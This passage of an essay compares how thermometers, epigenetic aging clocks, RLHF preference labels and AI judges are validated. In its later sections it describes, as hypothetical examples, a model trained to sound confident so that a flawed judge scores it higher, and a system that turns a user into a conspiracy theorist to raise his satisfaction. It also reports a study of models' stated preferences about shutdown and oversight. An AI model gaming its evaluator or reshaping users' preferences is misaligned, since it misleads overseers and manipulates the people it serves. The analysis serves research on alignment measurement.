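| 75 °C | 70 °C | 57 °C |
| 100 °C | 100 °C | 100 °C |

Each thermometer is right by its own standard, because its scale assumes that its own liquid expands evenly.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, tried to calculate true temperatures by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, for example, should end up halfway between the two temperatures. On De Luc's scale, where water boiled at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. He concluded that mercury was the best choice.

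But De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer. His result depended on that assumption. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler.

Even the fixed points of the temperature scale were hard to establish. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2 °C before boiling explosively. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the steam above boiling water, at standard pressure, gave a more reliable fixed point than the water itself.

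### A test that needed no theory of heat

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest requirement. If one type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. He could test this without knowing what heat is or how any substance expands.

Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers, which measure temperature by the pressure of trapped air, agreed much more closely. When Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, their readings stayed within 0.3 °C of each other up to about 340 °C. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

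His apparatus included some mercury thermometers, which he used to correct for air in the thin connecting tubes. This slight circularity was harmless because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly changed the result, and because mercury and air thermometers agreed well at moderate temperatures.

The test could rule thermometers out, but it couldn't prove that the air thermometer was correct. Thermometers all stuck at 50 °C would agree perfectly with each other. Several types might also have passed the test and still disagreed with each other. When Regnault tried a thermometer filled with a different gas, it read almost 3 °C lower than the air thermometer at about 320 °C.

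Agreement between instruments that work in different ways is stronger evidence. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which uses the electrical effect of heating two joined metals. None of these was fully reliable at such low temperatures, but all gave about −40 °C. Josiah Wedgwood had proposed a scale for the heat of pottery kilns based on how much clay shrinks. According to the NYU notes, the methods his critics preferred were each as poorly established as his, and their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

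### Correcting a scale with its own readings

Scientists often improve an instrument using results that depend on an earlier, less accurate one. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt, and then used thermometers to correct their sense of hot and cold. For example, a cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermometer shows that it is warmer in summer.

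Chang illustrates how this can work with a problem Daniel Fahrenheit faced. Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel's temperature affected the result. The vessel needed to start at the temperature of the mixture, which he was trying to find. Chang's solution is to start the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measure the mixture, bring the vessel to that temperature and repeat.

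Suppose that the fluids alone would settle at 40 °C, and that the vessel takes a quarter as much heat per degree as they do. If the vessel starts at 50 °C, the mixture settles at 42 °C. The next two rounds give 40.4 °C and 40.1 °C. Each round uses the wrong temperature from the round before, but the error shrinks by four-fifths.

Physicists later corrected the air thermometer in this way. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance. In 1854 he based one on an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁, turns some of it into work, and gives out the remaining heat Q₂ at a lower temperature T₂:

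T₁ ÷ T₂ = Q₁ ÷ Q₂

Nobody can build this engine, because it would have to run without friction. But theory implied that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show the same temperatures. An ideal gas stays at the same temperature when it flows through a narrow opening, while most real gases cool slightly. Thomson and James Joule measured this cooling and used it to calculate how far a real gas departs from the ideal. Their results, as reproduced in the NYU notes, show that the air thermometer was off by at most about 0.4 °C between 0 and 300 °C.

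The calculation treated the air thermometer's readings as approximately correct, so it relied on the instrument it was correcting. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier described how to continue by correcting the thermometer, using the corrected readings to estimate the correction again, and repeating the process. Researchers have to check that the corrections keep shrinking and that thermometers filled with different gases end up on the same scale.

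Regnault had chosen air thermometers because they agreed with each other. Their readings later matched, within half a degree, a scale that Thomson derived from a theory of engines. The theory also made new predictions, such as that no engine running between the temperatures of boiling and freezing water can turn more than about 27% of its heat into work, whatever fluid it uses.

### Did physicists discover temperature or construct it?

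Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and may correct it. In his view, the "real" values came into being only when scientists successfully connected the abstract concept to actual instruments, so scientists weren't getting closer to values that already existed. Scientists can judge progress by features such as precision, simplicity and scope, but not by closeness to the truth, because nobody can check that.

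The philosopher Bas van Fraassen similarly holds that scientists can't settle what temperature is before settling how to measure it, so they work out both answers together. This process is circular, but that seems a fatal problem only if one insists on starting without assumptions.

Tal reaches a related conclusion from official world time, a weighted average of many atomic clocks. The clocks that best matched earlier averages get the most weight. Tal accepts that the resulting stability provides real empirical knowledge, but regards it as knowledge about how the instruments behave, and thinks nobody can separate what people contributed to the stability from what nature did.

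In *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, Isaac (2019) accepts this history but defends a limited realism. One of his examples is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin estimated it from the random motion of tiny particles in a fluid, Robert Millikan from the electric charge of oil drops, and others from the blue of the sky. These methods relied on different assumptions but gave similar results. If the results had come mainly from the assumptions, they should have differed.

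Isaac also argues that numbers are harder to fudge than categories. Astronomers can change the definition of a planet to exclude Pluto, but nobody can redefine the distance between 98 and 101. Repeated measurements get closer together only if the thing they measure is stable. Isaac concludes that the stable points and the distances between them are real, even if the theory of temperature turns out to be wrong.

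The argument from different methods is more persuasive for aging research. Repeated readings can also converge because the instrument has a stable bias, as when two aging clocks respond to the same change in the blood. But Chang and Isaac both give weight to agreement that might not have occurred, so a researcher can test a clock without first choosing between them.

### Aging clocks against the same evidence

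Temperature had four kinds of support. Thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, physically different methods converged, a theory predicted new effects, and thermometers responded correctly to things known to heat or cool, such as fire and ice.

Aging clocks meet the requirement of agreement within one type fairly well when a laboratory analyzes the same blood twice. Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026) tested 18 DNA clocks in *Biological Versus Technical Reliability of Epigenetic Clocks and Implications for Disease Prognosis*. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in readings that comes from differences between people rather than between repeat readings of the same person. Most clocks scored above 0.9 on repeat tests of the same blood.

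The clocks did much worse when people gave several blood samples within hours or days. Most then scored about 0.4 to 0.7, and none reached 0.9. A biological age that is supposed to reflect decades of aging shouldn't change much in that time. In one data set, 34 people gave four samples in about five hours, with a meal in between, and many clocks had only moderate or poor reliability. The meal didn't push readings consistently up or down, so the changes looked like random noise.

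These scores may understate the clocks' reliability, because the people in three of the four data sets were aged 18 to 27, and the intraclass correlation is lower when people differ less from one another. If the variance between repeat readings is 3, the score is 0.75 in a group where the variance between people is 9, but 0.5 where it is 3. Stricter rules might also help, as they did with boiling water. For example, researchers could always take blood at the same hour from people who have fasted.

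Evidence from different methods is weaker. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different numbers, but both showed the same bath as hotter, so a table could convert 44 °C on one to 50 °C on the other. No table can convert between the heart ultrasound and blood-based aging clocks that Amster and colleagues compared, because their results mostly differed on who was aging fastest, as well as on how much faster.

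Researchers may also explain away a reading that doesn't fit. *Epigenetic ageing is accelerated in drug-resistant epilepsy* reports that three DNA clocks put the same patients' average age 8.5 years above, 15.6 years above and 10.7 years below their actual age. It takes the first two results as signs of accelerated aging but warns against reading the third as slower aging, because that clock, PhenoAge, was trained on measures that predict death. That caution is sensible, but the other two clocks differ by seven years, so at least one of them must also be substantially wrong. Comparing the patients with healthy people whose samples went through the same laboratory process would be more informative than any of the three averages.

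Aging research also lacks a theory that does what thermodynamics did for temperature. Kriukov and colleagues note that developers can build many accurate age predictors from almost entirely different sets of DNA sites. Agreement among these predictors is weaker evidence than Pouillet's agreement between different instruments, because they all learned from the same label, chronological age, and were bound to agree about it. Some newer clocks start from a biological hypothesis, such as the idea that random changes in DNA marks build up over time. These clocks could provide better evidence if the hypothesis predicted something specific that nobody had yet observed, such as how much a treatment would change a different kind of clock.

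The hardest requirement to meet is having an intervention already known to change the quantity. People knew that fire heats water before they had thermometers, but no treatment is known for certain to slow human aging. In *Turning back time*, Johnson and Sinclair (2026) found 41 human studies that tested treatments on newer DNA clocks, and concluded that many kinds of treatment, including drugs, supplements and lifestyle changes, can lower the clocks' readings. Johnson works for a company that developed a clock. The studies show that the readings can change, but not whether they change because aging has slowed. Kriukov and colleagues remark that such trials can end up as tests of the clock instead of the treatment.

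In *A Multidomain Lifestyle Intervention Is Associated With Improved Functional Trajectories*, a small trial in frail older adults, PhenoAge fell by 0.9 years over six months in the 16 treated people with DNA data and rose by 4.1 years in the eight controls, a significant difference (p = 0.03). The Horvath and Hannum clocks showed no significant differences. Most of the PhenoAge effect came from the increase in the controls, and a four-year rise in six months is more likely to be noise or a short-term change than aging.

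Aging clocks are still new, and thermometers would arguably have failed most of these tests in 1750 too. But temperature had an advantage that aging may never have. Two objects left in contact reach the same temperature, so one number can describe both, whereas a person's heart and kidneys don't drift toward the same age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that some concepts, such as poverty, have too many sides for a single scale to capture without losing meaning. Biological age may be one of these concepts, in which case better instruments wouldn't make a single scale adequate.

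### Predicting disease and death directly

Researchers could instead drop biological age and predict what they care about, such as strokes, dementia or death. One reason, Kriukov and colleagues argue, is that reducing many measurements to one number can discard information. Suppose two 60-year-old women both have a biological age of 65, one because of failing kidneys and the other because of narrowed arteries. A doctor who sees only the number would give them the same risk of a stroke. With unlimited data, a prediction based on the number could not be more accurate than the best prediction based on the original measurements, since anyone who has the measurements can calculate the number.

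When data are limited, a summary can predict an outcome better than a new model trained on the underlying measurements. If a study includes only 50 people who developed a disease, a new model can't learn reliable weights for thousands of DNA sites. A biological age calculated by a model already trained on a larger sample might predict the disease better.

Comparing predictions from a constructed quantity with predictions made directly from the full measurements also tests the construct. Once we know the temperature of a bath, we learn nothing more about the bath from how each thermometer reached its reading. Similarly, if a biological age predicted every age-related disease about as well as the full measurements did, that would be good evidence for a common process behind the diseases. Brain age did badly on this kind of test when Tetereva and Pat compared it with models trained directly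 to predict cognition.

Large health models extend direct prediction to many outcomes at once. They use methods developed for language models, but learn from sequences of health events instead of text. Such a model can estimate, for example, how a diagnosis of hardened arteries changes a person's chance of a later stroke. Kriukov and colleagues cite BEHRT, Life2Vec and Delphi-2M as evidence that these models can make accurate predictions when they have enough data. They expect large health models to become more useful than aging clocks, but concede that nobody has yet shown that they are better. The models also need very large collections of detailed health records, which most research groups don't have.

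A large health model can also produce a biological age by finding the age at which a person's sequence of health events would be most likely. If a 50-year-old man's medical history would be most likely at 58, his biological age is 58. This measure could meet the four criteria that Kriukov and colleagues set for biological age, and the model's separate disease predictions would remain available. They recommend that future clocks work this way, first predicting the risks of many diseases and then combining them into one number.

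A summary number is useful partly because many patients will find "your body is like that of a 65-year-old" easier to understand than a list of 20 probabilities. But it can also give them false confidence, because almost no published clock reports how uncertain an individual result is. A statement such as "65, probably between 58 and 72" would be less striking but more honest.

The case for a summary is stronger in clinical trials. A treatment that slows aging should delay many diseases, but each might be too rare to show a difference within two years. Testing many outcomes separately would also make a false positive more likely, as testing many clocks does. A single outcome chosen in advance avoids this problem, and it doesn't have to be a biological age. Researchers could combine the predicted risks of several diseases, using weights published before the trial.

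Researchers who predict an outcome directly still need to follow people for longer. In a short trial, a predicted risk of stroke is a substitute for actual strokes, and like an aging clock's reading, it could fall without any real benefit. Researchers can test for this by continuing to record strokes and deaths after the trial's main result.

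## Human preferences as a training target

Developers who want an AI system to give helpful, tactful or fair answers have no event to count, whereas researchers who predict strokes can eventually count the strokes. Developers can check a calculation automatically or run code to see whether it works, but for many other answers they rely on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, and developers train the system to give the kind of answers people chose.

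### From comparisons to scores

A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers write guidelines for raters, who then interpret them, so a single choice often combines several aims, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

Developers then train a reward model on these choices. It is usually a language model adapted to output one number, r, for each answer. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores to the choices:

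P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. If a leads by 1.1, its chance is 75%, and if it leads by 3, its chance is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, learns from the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

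The comparisons fix only differences in r, because adding ten points to every score would leave every predicted choice unchanged. When Christian and colleagues scored the same one-word answers with ten public reward models, the models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, but the gap between those averages has no meaning. Raters also compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't show whether a good answer to a medical question is better than a good poem. The differences that the comparisons do fix hold only for the raters, prompts and guidelines used to collect them.

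A lead of 1.1 also doesn't show what individual raters think. Every rater might pick answer a three times out of four, or three-quarters of them might always pick a and the rest always pick b. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify the mix of preferences among raters, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers.

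Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. If each rater makes only one comparison, the votes on every pair split evenly, just as they would if all the raters were indifferent and picked at random. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because divided raters always put B in the middle, while indifferent raters do so only a third of the time.

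### Three groups and a tie

Suppose raters fall into three equal groups. One group ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This circle of majorities is called a Condorcet cycle.

To match these votes, A's score would have to be 0.69 above B's, B's 0.69 above C's, and C's 0.69 above A's, which is impossible. The best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score and predicts that every vote will split evenly, even though each group has a clear favorite. Adding more raters in the same proportions wouldn't change this.

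A small change in group sizes would also break the tie. If the group that favors A grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, A gets the highest score by a tiny margin. A system trained hard enough to raise r would then always answer A, although 66% of raters prefer C to A.

The scores are equal because the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a result that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits to Siththaranjan and colleagues. The Borda count is an old voting method that gives an option one point for every rival that each voter ranks below it. With one voter from each group, every answer gets three points.

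This can overrule a majority even without a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of five people choosing a favorite color. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. A majority prefers blue to each of the other colors, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. If raters compared every pair equally often, the fitted formula would predict that 58% of people choose red over blue, when only 40% do.

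It is unclear how common cycles are in practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. That result must also depend on other conditions, because if people rank three answers at random, majorities form a cycle only about 9% of the time, even with many voters. Raters who mostly agree, as they would when comparing a correct answer with a wrong one, may produce no cycles.

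Developers can avoid the problem by not giving each answer a single score. Some models take two answers at once and predict which one people would choose, so they can represent a cycle. But according to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), the computation needed to rank answers this way grows with the square of the number of answers. Ranking 64 answers takes 2,016 comparisons, while a model that scores each answer separately needs only 64 scores. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes another method, for finding a way of answering that no other would beat in a vote. For the three groups, that means giving each answer a third of the time.

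### Whether raters have a preference to report

Training on human preferences assumes that raters have preferences and that their choices reveal them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people asked the same survey question months apart often give unrelated answers, apparently because they have no opinion and want to be cooperative.

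Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same inconsistency in two public data sets in which people rated AI answers or prompts on a scale of up to 100. In PRISM, when one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, the ratings were at least 15 points apart in 20% of cases. One person rated the same exchange of greetings between a user and the AI at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts differed only in wording, 29% of the pairs of ratings were more than 15 points apart.

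The inconsistent raters also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data toward permissiveness. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look very consistent, so the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may partly reflect how people use the scale. Nobody has shown that removing these raters produces a better reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

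In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants did not report 91% of the swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. They could no longer see the original pair when explaining their choice. A few may also have noticed without wanting to object, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Still, a rater's explanation is weak evidence that the choice reflects a settled preference.

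Raters' choices can also depend on what they believe about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a driving simulator experiment that people's beliefs about a self-driving car's abilities significantly affected which driving they preferred. Someone who doubts that the car could complete a bold maneuver may prefer a cautious one.

### How much depends on the instrument

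Different aging clocks can give different results for the same blood, and different ways of asking about preferences can likewise give different answers. Hung (August 2026) measured this effect in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, for the preferences AI models state about themselves. Some researchers use such statements to study whether AI systems have a welfare that matters.

Hung asked eight language models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, losing memory between conversations and human oversight. Each model faced each outcome through five instruments, five times each:

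- choosing between two described situations
- predicting its own choice between two situations
- collecting points until a cost, described in numbers, became too high
- doing the same with the cost described in words
- stating how much of one outcome it would trade for another

Three models, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers, so the main analysis covers five. Hung split the differences between the models' orderings of the outcomes into a part that all the instruments shared and a part that changed with the instrument. The changing part made up 87.6% of the differences. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the same calculation put that part at 28% on average and rarely above 37%, so imprecise measurement doesn't explain the result.

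The two kinds of choice agreed almost perfectly with each other (a correlation of 0.99), and the two kinds of point collection agreed fairly closely (0.86). But choices between situations had correlations of only 0.01 and −0.29 with the two point-collection tasks. Someone who used only the two kinds of choice would have found excellent agreement but learned little about what the models preferred, because similar methods can share the same error. Human oversight was the only outcome on which differences between models were reliable enough to meet the usual standard for individual decisions. Hung estimates that a whole profile would need about 38 instruments to reach that standard.

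The 87.6% figure describes five AI models, not human raters. It is a share of the differences between models, which made up only about a fifth of all the variation in the scores. The study is relevant to RLHF mainly for its design. Preference data sets rarely come from asking the same people about the same answers in several ways, so their users usually can't separate the rater's effect on the scores from the question's.

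Reward models vary too. Christian and colleagues gave ten leading public models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer, up to about 256,000 of them. All the rankings were positively correlated, but they differed considerably. One model gave its top scores to words such as "love" and "wonder." Another from the same developer put "freedom" first, and its lowest-scoring answers included fragments of computer code and the word "homosexuals." Christian and colleagues suspect that word scored low because such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data.

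Some of the differences came from the language models the developers started with, before any preference training. This is worrying because reward models are supposed to represent human judgment. However, one-word answers are unlike most of what reward models score in practice, and two models could disagree about code fragments but still agree about whole paragraphs.

### Values or surface features

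If the careful answers a rater prefers are always also the formal ones, the rater's choices can't show which quality mattered. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models infer from such choices.

In one experiment, researchers showed each model 5, 20 or 40 past choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user always preferred a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that puts justice first. The model then predicted whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that puts justice first. Across nine models and about 105,000 predictions, the models followed the user's apparent value (such as avoiding harm) 30% of the time and the style (such as formality) 70% of the time. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the share that did so to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step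 lowered it to 25%.

The user's past choices fit both explanations equally well, so neither prediction is wrong. Sluiskes and colleagues showed the same problem in a simulation where true and false markers of aging looked identical when plotted against age. More examples of the same kind can't separate the two explanations, and the results for 5 and 40 examples were nearly the same. In a related task, people predicted the value-based choice 91% of the time, but they had been told which value the user held. Nobody tested whether people do better than the models when they have to infer the value from the choices alone.

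The 30% is therefore best read as the models' default when the data are ambiguous. That default is still discouraging, because most people would probably prefer an assistant that generalized from their concern about harm rather than their taste in prose. The experiment only showed models examples in a prompt, and a reward model trained on thousands of choices might behave differently.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed this ambiguity by describing the user directly. It combined 18 sets of values, based on real answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and wordy or concise. It then tested how well four general language models and two trained reward models could pick the answer the user would prefer, using 165,888 pairs of answers.

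With no information about the user, the best model was right 42% of the time. With a full profile, including about 200 statements about values, it reached about 75%. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy exceeded 99%. The models seemed able to apply a value when it was pointed out to them, but often failed to find it in a long profile. However, the 99% is partly a result of how Ghate and colleagues selected the pairs, because they kept only those that GPT-4.1, a strong model, answered correctly when given the relevant facts.

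When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models chose the style match more often, by about 33 percentage points. This also happened when the profile contained four statements of each kind, so the length of the profile wasn't the cause. The profile didn't indicate whether values or style mattered more to the user, so here too the result shows a tendency, not an error rate. Without any profile, the models tended to favor secular answers, and most favored long ones. A developer who used the models' choices without adjustment would be training toward those tastes.

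### What a preference label might measure

Whether any of this counts as a mistake depends on what the labels are supposed to measure, and researchers disagree about that.

One view is that a person's values are a hidden fact that their choices reveal imperfectly. In inverse reinforcement learning, which follows this view, researchers assume that a person acts roughly to maximize some reward, and look for the reward that best explains the person's behavior (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). A common version makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(βU), where U is how much the person values the option and β is how reliably they choose what they value. With two options, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula with r = βU.

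Choices alone don't separate how well a person chooses (β) from what they value (U). Someone who values honesty and chooses well behaves exactly like someone who hates honesty and always chooses the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second, absurd explanation. Researchers have to assume something about how people make mistakes before they can infer what people value, much as the builders of aging clocks have to assume something about how markers respond to aging.

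In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea of hidden values further by proposing that a very powerful AI should aim for people's extrapolated volition, roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. On this view, a rater's choice can be wrong even if the rater never changes their mind. But nobody can observe what a person would want after ideal reflection, and the answer may depend on what they learn first and whom they talk to. Someone has to choose a procedure for the reflection, and two reasonable procedures could give different volitions for the same person.

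Psychologists such as Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In their experiments, people chose one option over another but rated the rejected option higher on a numerical scale. If raters did the same with AI answers, a developer who collected comparisons and a developer who collected ratings would train toward opposite answers, even if both recorded the raters' judgments accurately.

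This resembles operationalism about brain age, but it doesn't make every label arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks an answer in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference, which is reasonable to train on. They want developers to separate such preferences from answers by people with no view, and from effects of wording that a system shouldn't learn. Asking the same person again in different words would help with both.

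Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the target should be the standards appropriate to an AI system's role, such as that of a good assistant, instead of preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They point out that raters in RLHF already judge something like this when they say which answer follows the instructions better, rather than which would make their own lives go better. They still think a single score is adequate for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade comfort against time.

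An agreed standard would make good conduct more like bone age, since a label could be wrong by the standard even if the rater sincerely preferred it. Good conduct would then share bone age's weakness, because people can agree on a bad standard. People who disagree about what a good assistant does would also have to settle that disagreement before anyone could measure good conduct.

Supporters of pluralistic alignment accept that there may be several legitimate targets. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three aims. Applied to the three groups of raters, each would keep information that the tied scores lose. A system designed to cover the range of views would present the case for A, B and C. One designed to adapt to the user would recommend A to someone from the group that favors A. One designed to match a population would answer A, B and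 C a third of the time each.

The last aim has something close to ground truth, because a survey can measure how many people give each answer. But developers must specify which people they mean. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equal groups in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that reversed the two figures would match the overall 50% but be wrong about both groups. And if people construct their answers, a survey with different wording could have produced different shares to match.

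### Systems that change the preferences they learn from

A system that people use every day may also change what they prefer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly because of what the AI does.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one earns a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that earns +100. If doing nothing earns zero, showing him conspiracy theories earns the same total after two steps and a higher total after three. A system that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction over three or more steps, counting how satisfied he is at each step, will therefore always convert him. Recommender systems trained to maximize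 clicks over time have a similar objective.

Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep showing him conspiracy theories and hold him to views he might otherwise have abandoned. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define the objective and found that each one either allowed influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that the best policy was often to do nothing. The numbers in Bob's example could also describe a teacher who gets a reluctant student to love music, so the mathematics alone can't separate good influence from bad.

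These invented examples show what an objective rewards, not what existing systems do. Bob would make the system's predictions look accurate because he really does like what it shows him, much like the patients and parolees whose risk scores changed their outcomes. There is some evidence that just asking people questions can change them. Wu cites experiments in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

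### How far the comparison with brain age holds

Developers often judge a reward model by how accurately it predicts human choices on pairs kept out of training. Like a brain-age model's error in predicting chronological age, this accuracy measures agreement with a proxy label.

Wu's experiments show that a reward model's accuracy can barely change when many of its training labels are wrong. Wu trained reward models after swapping some of the labels in a public data set, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap in score between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It fell by half when 16% of the labels were swapped for a small model, and when 33% were swapped for a larger one.

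A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful. If 80% of raters prefer an answer and 20% of the labels are swapped at random, 68% of the labels will still favor that answer, though the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. Swapping labels only on the pairs with the closest scores did far more harm than swapping at random, and raters are probably least certain about those pairs.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels swapped, so that they carried no information, the picks were no better than random, yet the reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of answers grew. This would happen even with random scores, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of eight. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test measures how much of those labels' information was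 lost, not whether the labels were right.

The biomarker paradox doesn't carry over directly to RLHF. Aging researchers already know a person's age and interpret the model's error, so a perfect age predictor would leave them nothing to interpret. RLHF uses the prediction itself, so a reward model that predicted every choice perfectly would still be useful. However, it would also reproduce any flaws in those choices, such as a bias toward long answers. In that respect it is more like the hospital algorithm that accurately predicted the cost of care when the hospital wanted to know who was ill.

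The labels also differ, because a birth certificate settles someone's chronological age, while a preference label is a judgment that another competent person may reject. The participants in Wu's study agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time, and the researchers who built the data set had agreed with their own raters 63% of the time. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the reward model is poor or that people disagree, and high accuracy can mean that the raters were unusually alike.

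People have an advantage over brains as a source of evidence because they can object to what a system infers about them. The 60-year-old woman can't tell whether her brain age of 66 is wrong by thinking about it, but she can tell an assistant that it has misunderstood what she cares about, and explain why. She can be mistaken, as the swapped choices show, though people notice swaps more often when the subject is their own moral views. Her objection can still reveal that a reward model has learned the wrong thing from her choices, if someone asks her. RLHF usually records a rater's choice once and never shows the rater what the system learned from it.

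## AI judges and written standards of conduct

Asking people to compare answers is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model instead. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes how these AI judges now score, rank and criticize other models' outputs. In training, the judge usually applies a written standard of conduct, and its grades replace the human choices used in RLHF.

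### From written principles to a grade

Training from AI feedback typically goes like this:

1. The developer writes principles, for example that answers should be honest and shouldn't help anyone cause harm.
2. An AI judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that fits the principles better.
3. The developer trains a reward model on these picks and uses it to train a language model, just as in RLHF.
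4. An AI judge evaluates the trained model. It may belong to the same family as the first judge or have learned from similar data.

People take part directly only in the first step. The judge learned from human writing, and often from human preferences too, so its choices give some information about what people think, but no person has checked the particular answers it chooses between. Later steps include independent evidence only if the developer adds it, for instance by running code the model has written or comparing its answer to a math problem with a known solution.

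For example, a model might answer 1,000 factual questions and get 700 right. The judge approves 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, or 720 in all, but it approves 60% of wrong answers if they sound confident. Training then teaches the model to sound confident every time, without teaching it any facts. The judge now approves 630 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so the score rises from 72% to 81% while the number of right answers stays at 700. A second judge with the same weakness would also give the model a higher score.

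Sometimes one model fills several of these roles. Silva and colleagues describe a method called Meta-Rewarding, in which a single model writes answers, judges them, and then judges its own judgments to produce more training data. The model's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks use a different language model to pick the winners, so the gains are evidence that a second model rated the new answers higher, and only indirect evidence that people would.

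### The argument that AI judging is circular

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that using one language model to justify the output of another is "circular by construction". They define the support for a claim as the observations behind it together with the rules that lead from those observations to the claim. A step adds support only if it brings in a new observation or a new validated rule, and asking a language model for its opinion brings in neither. They use the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a system records that opinion as an observation anyway, so that the claim gains status but no support.

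Their main theorem is about AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. It has three assumptions:

- The system treats the agent's claims and the tools' outputs as the same kind of thing.
- It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation.
- Outputs from language models can affect which claims it accepts.

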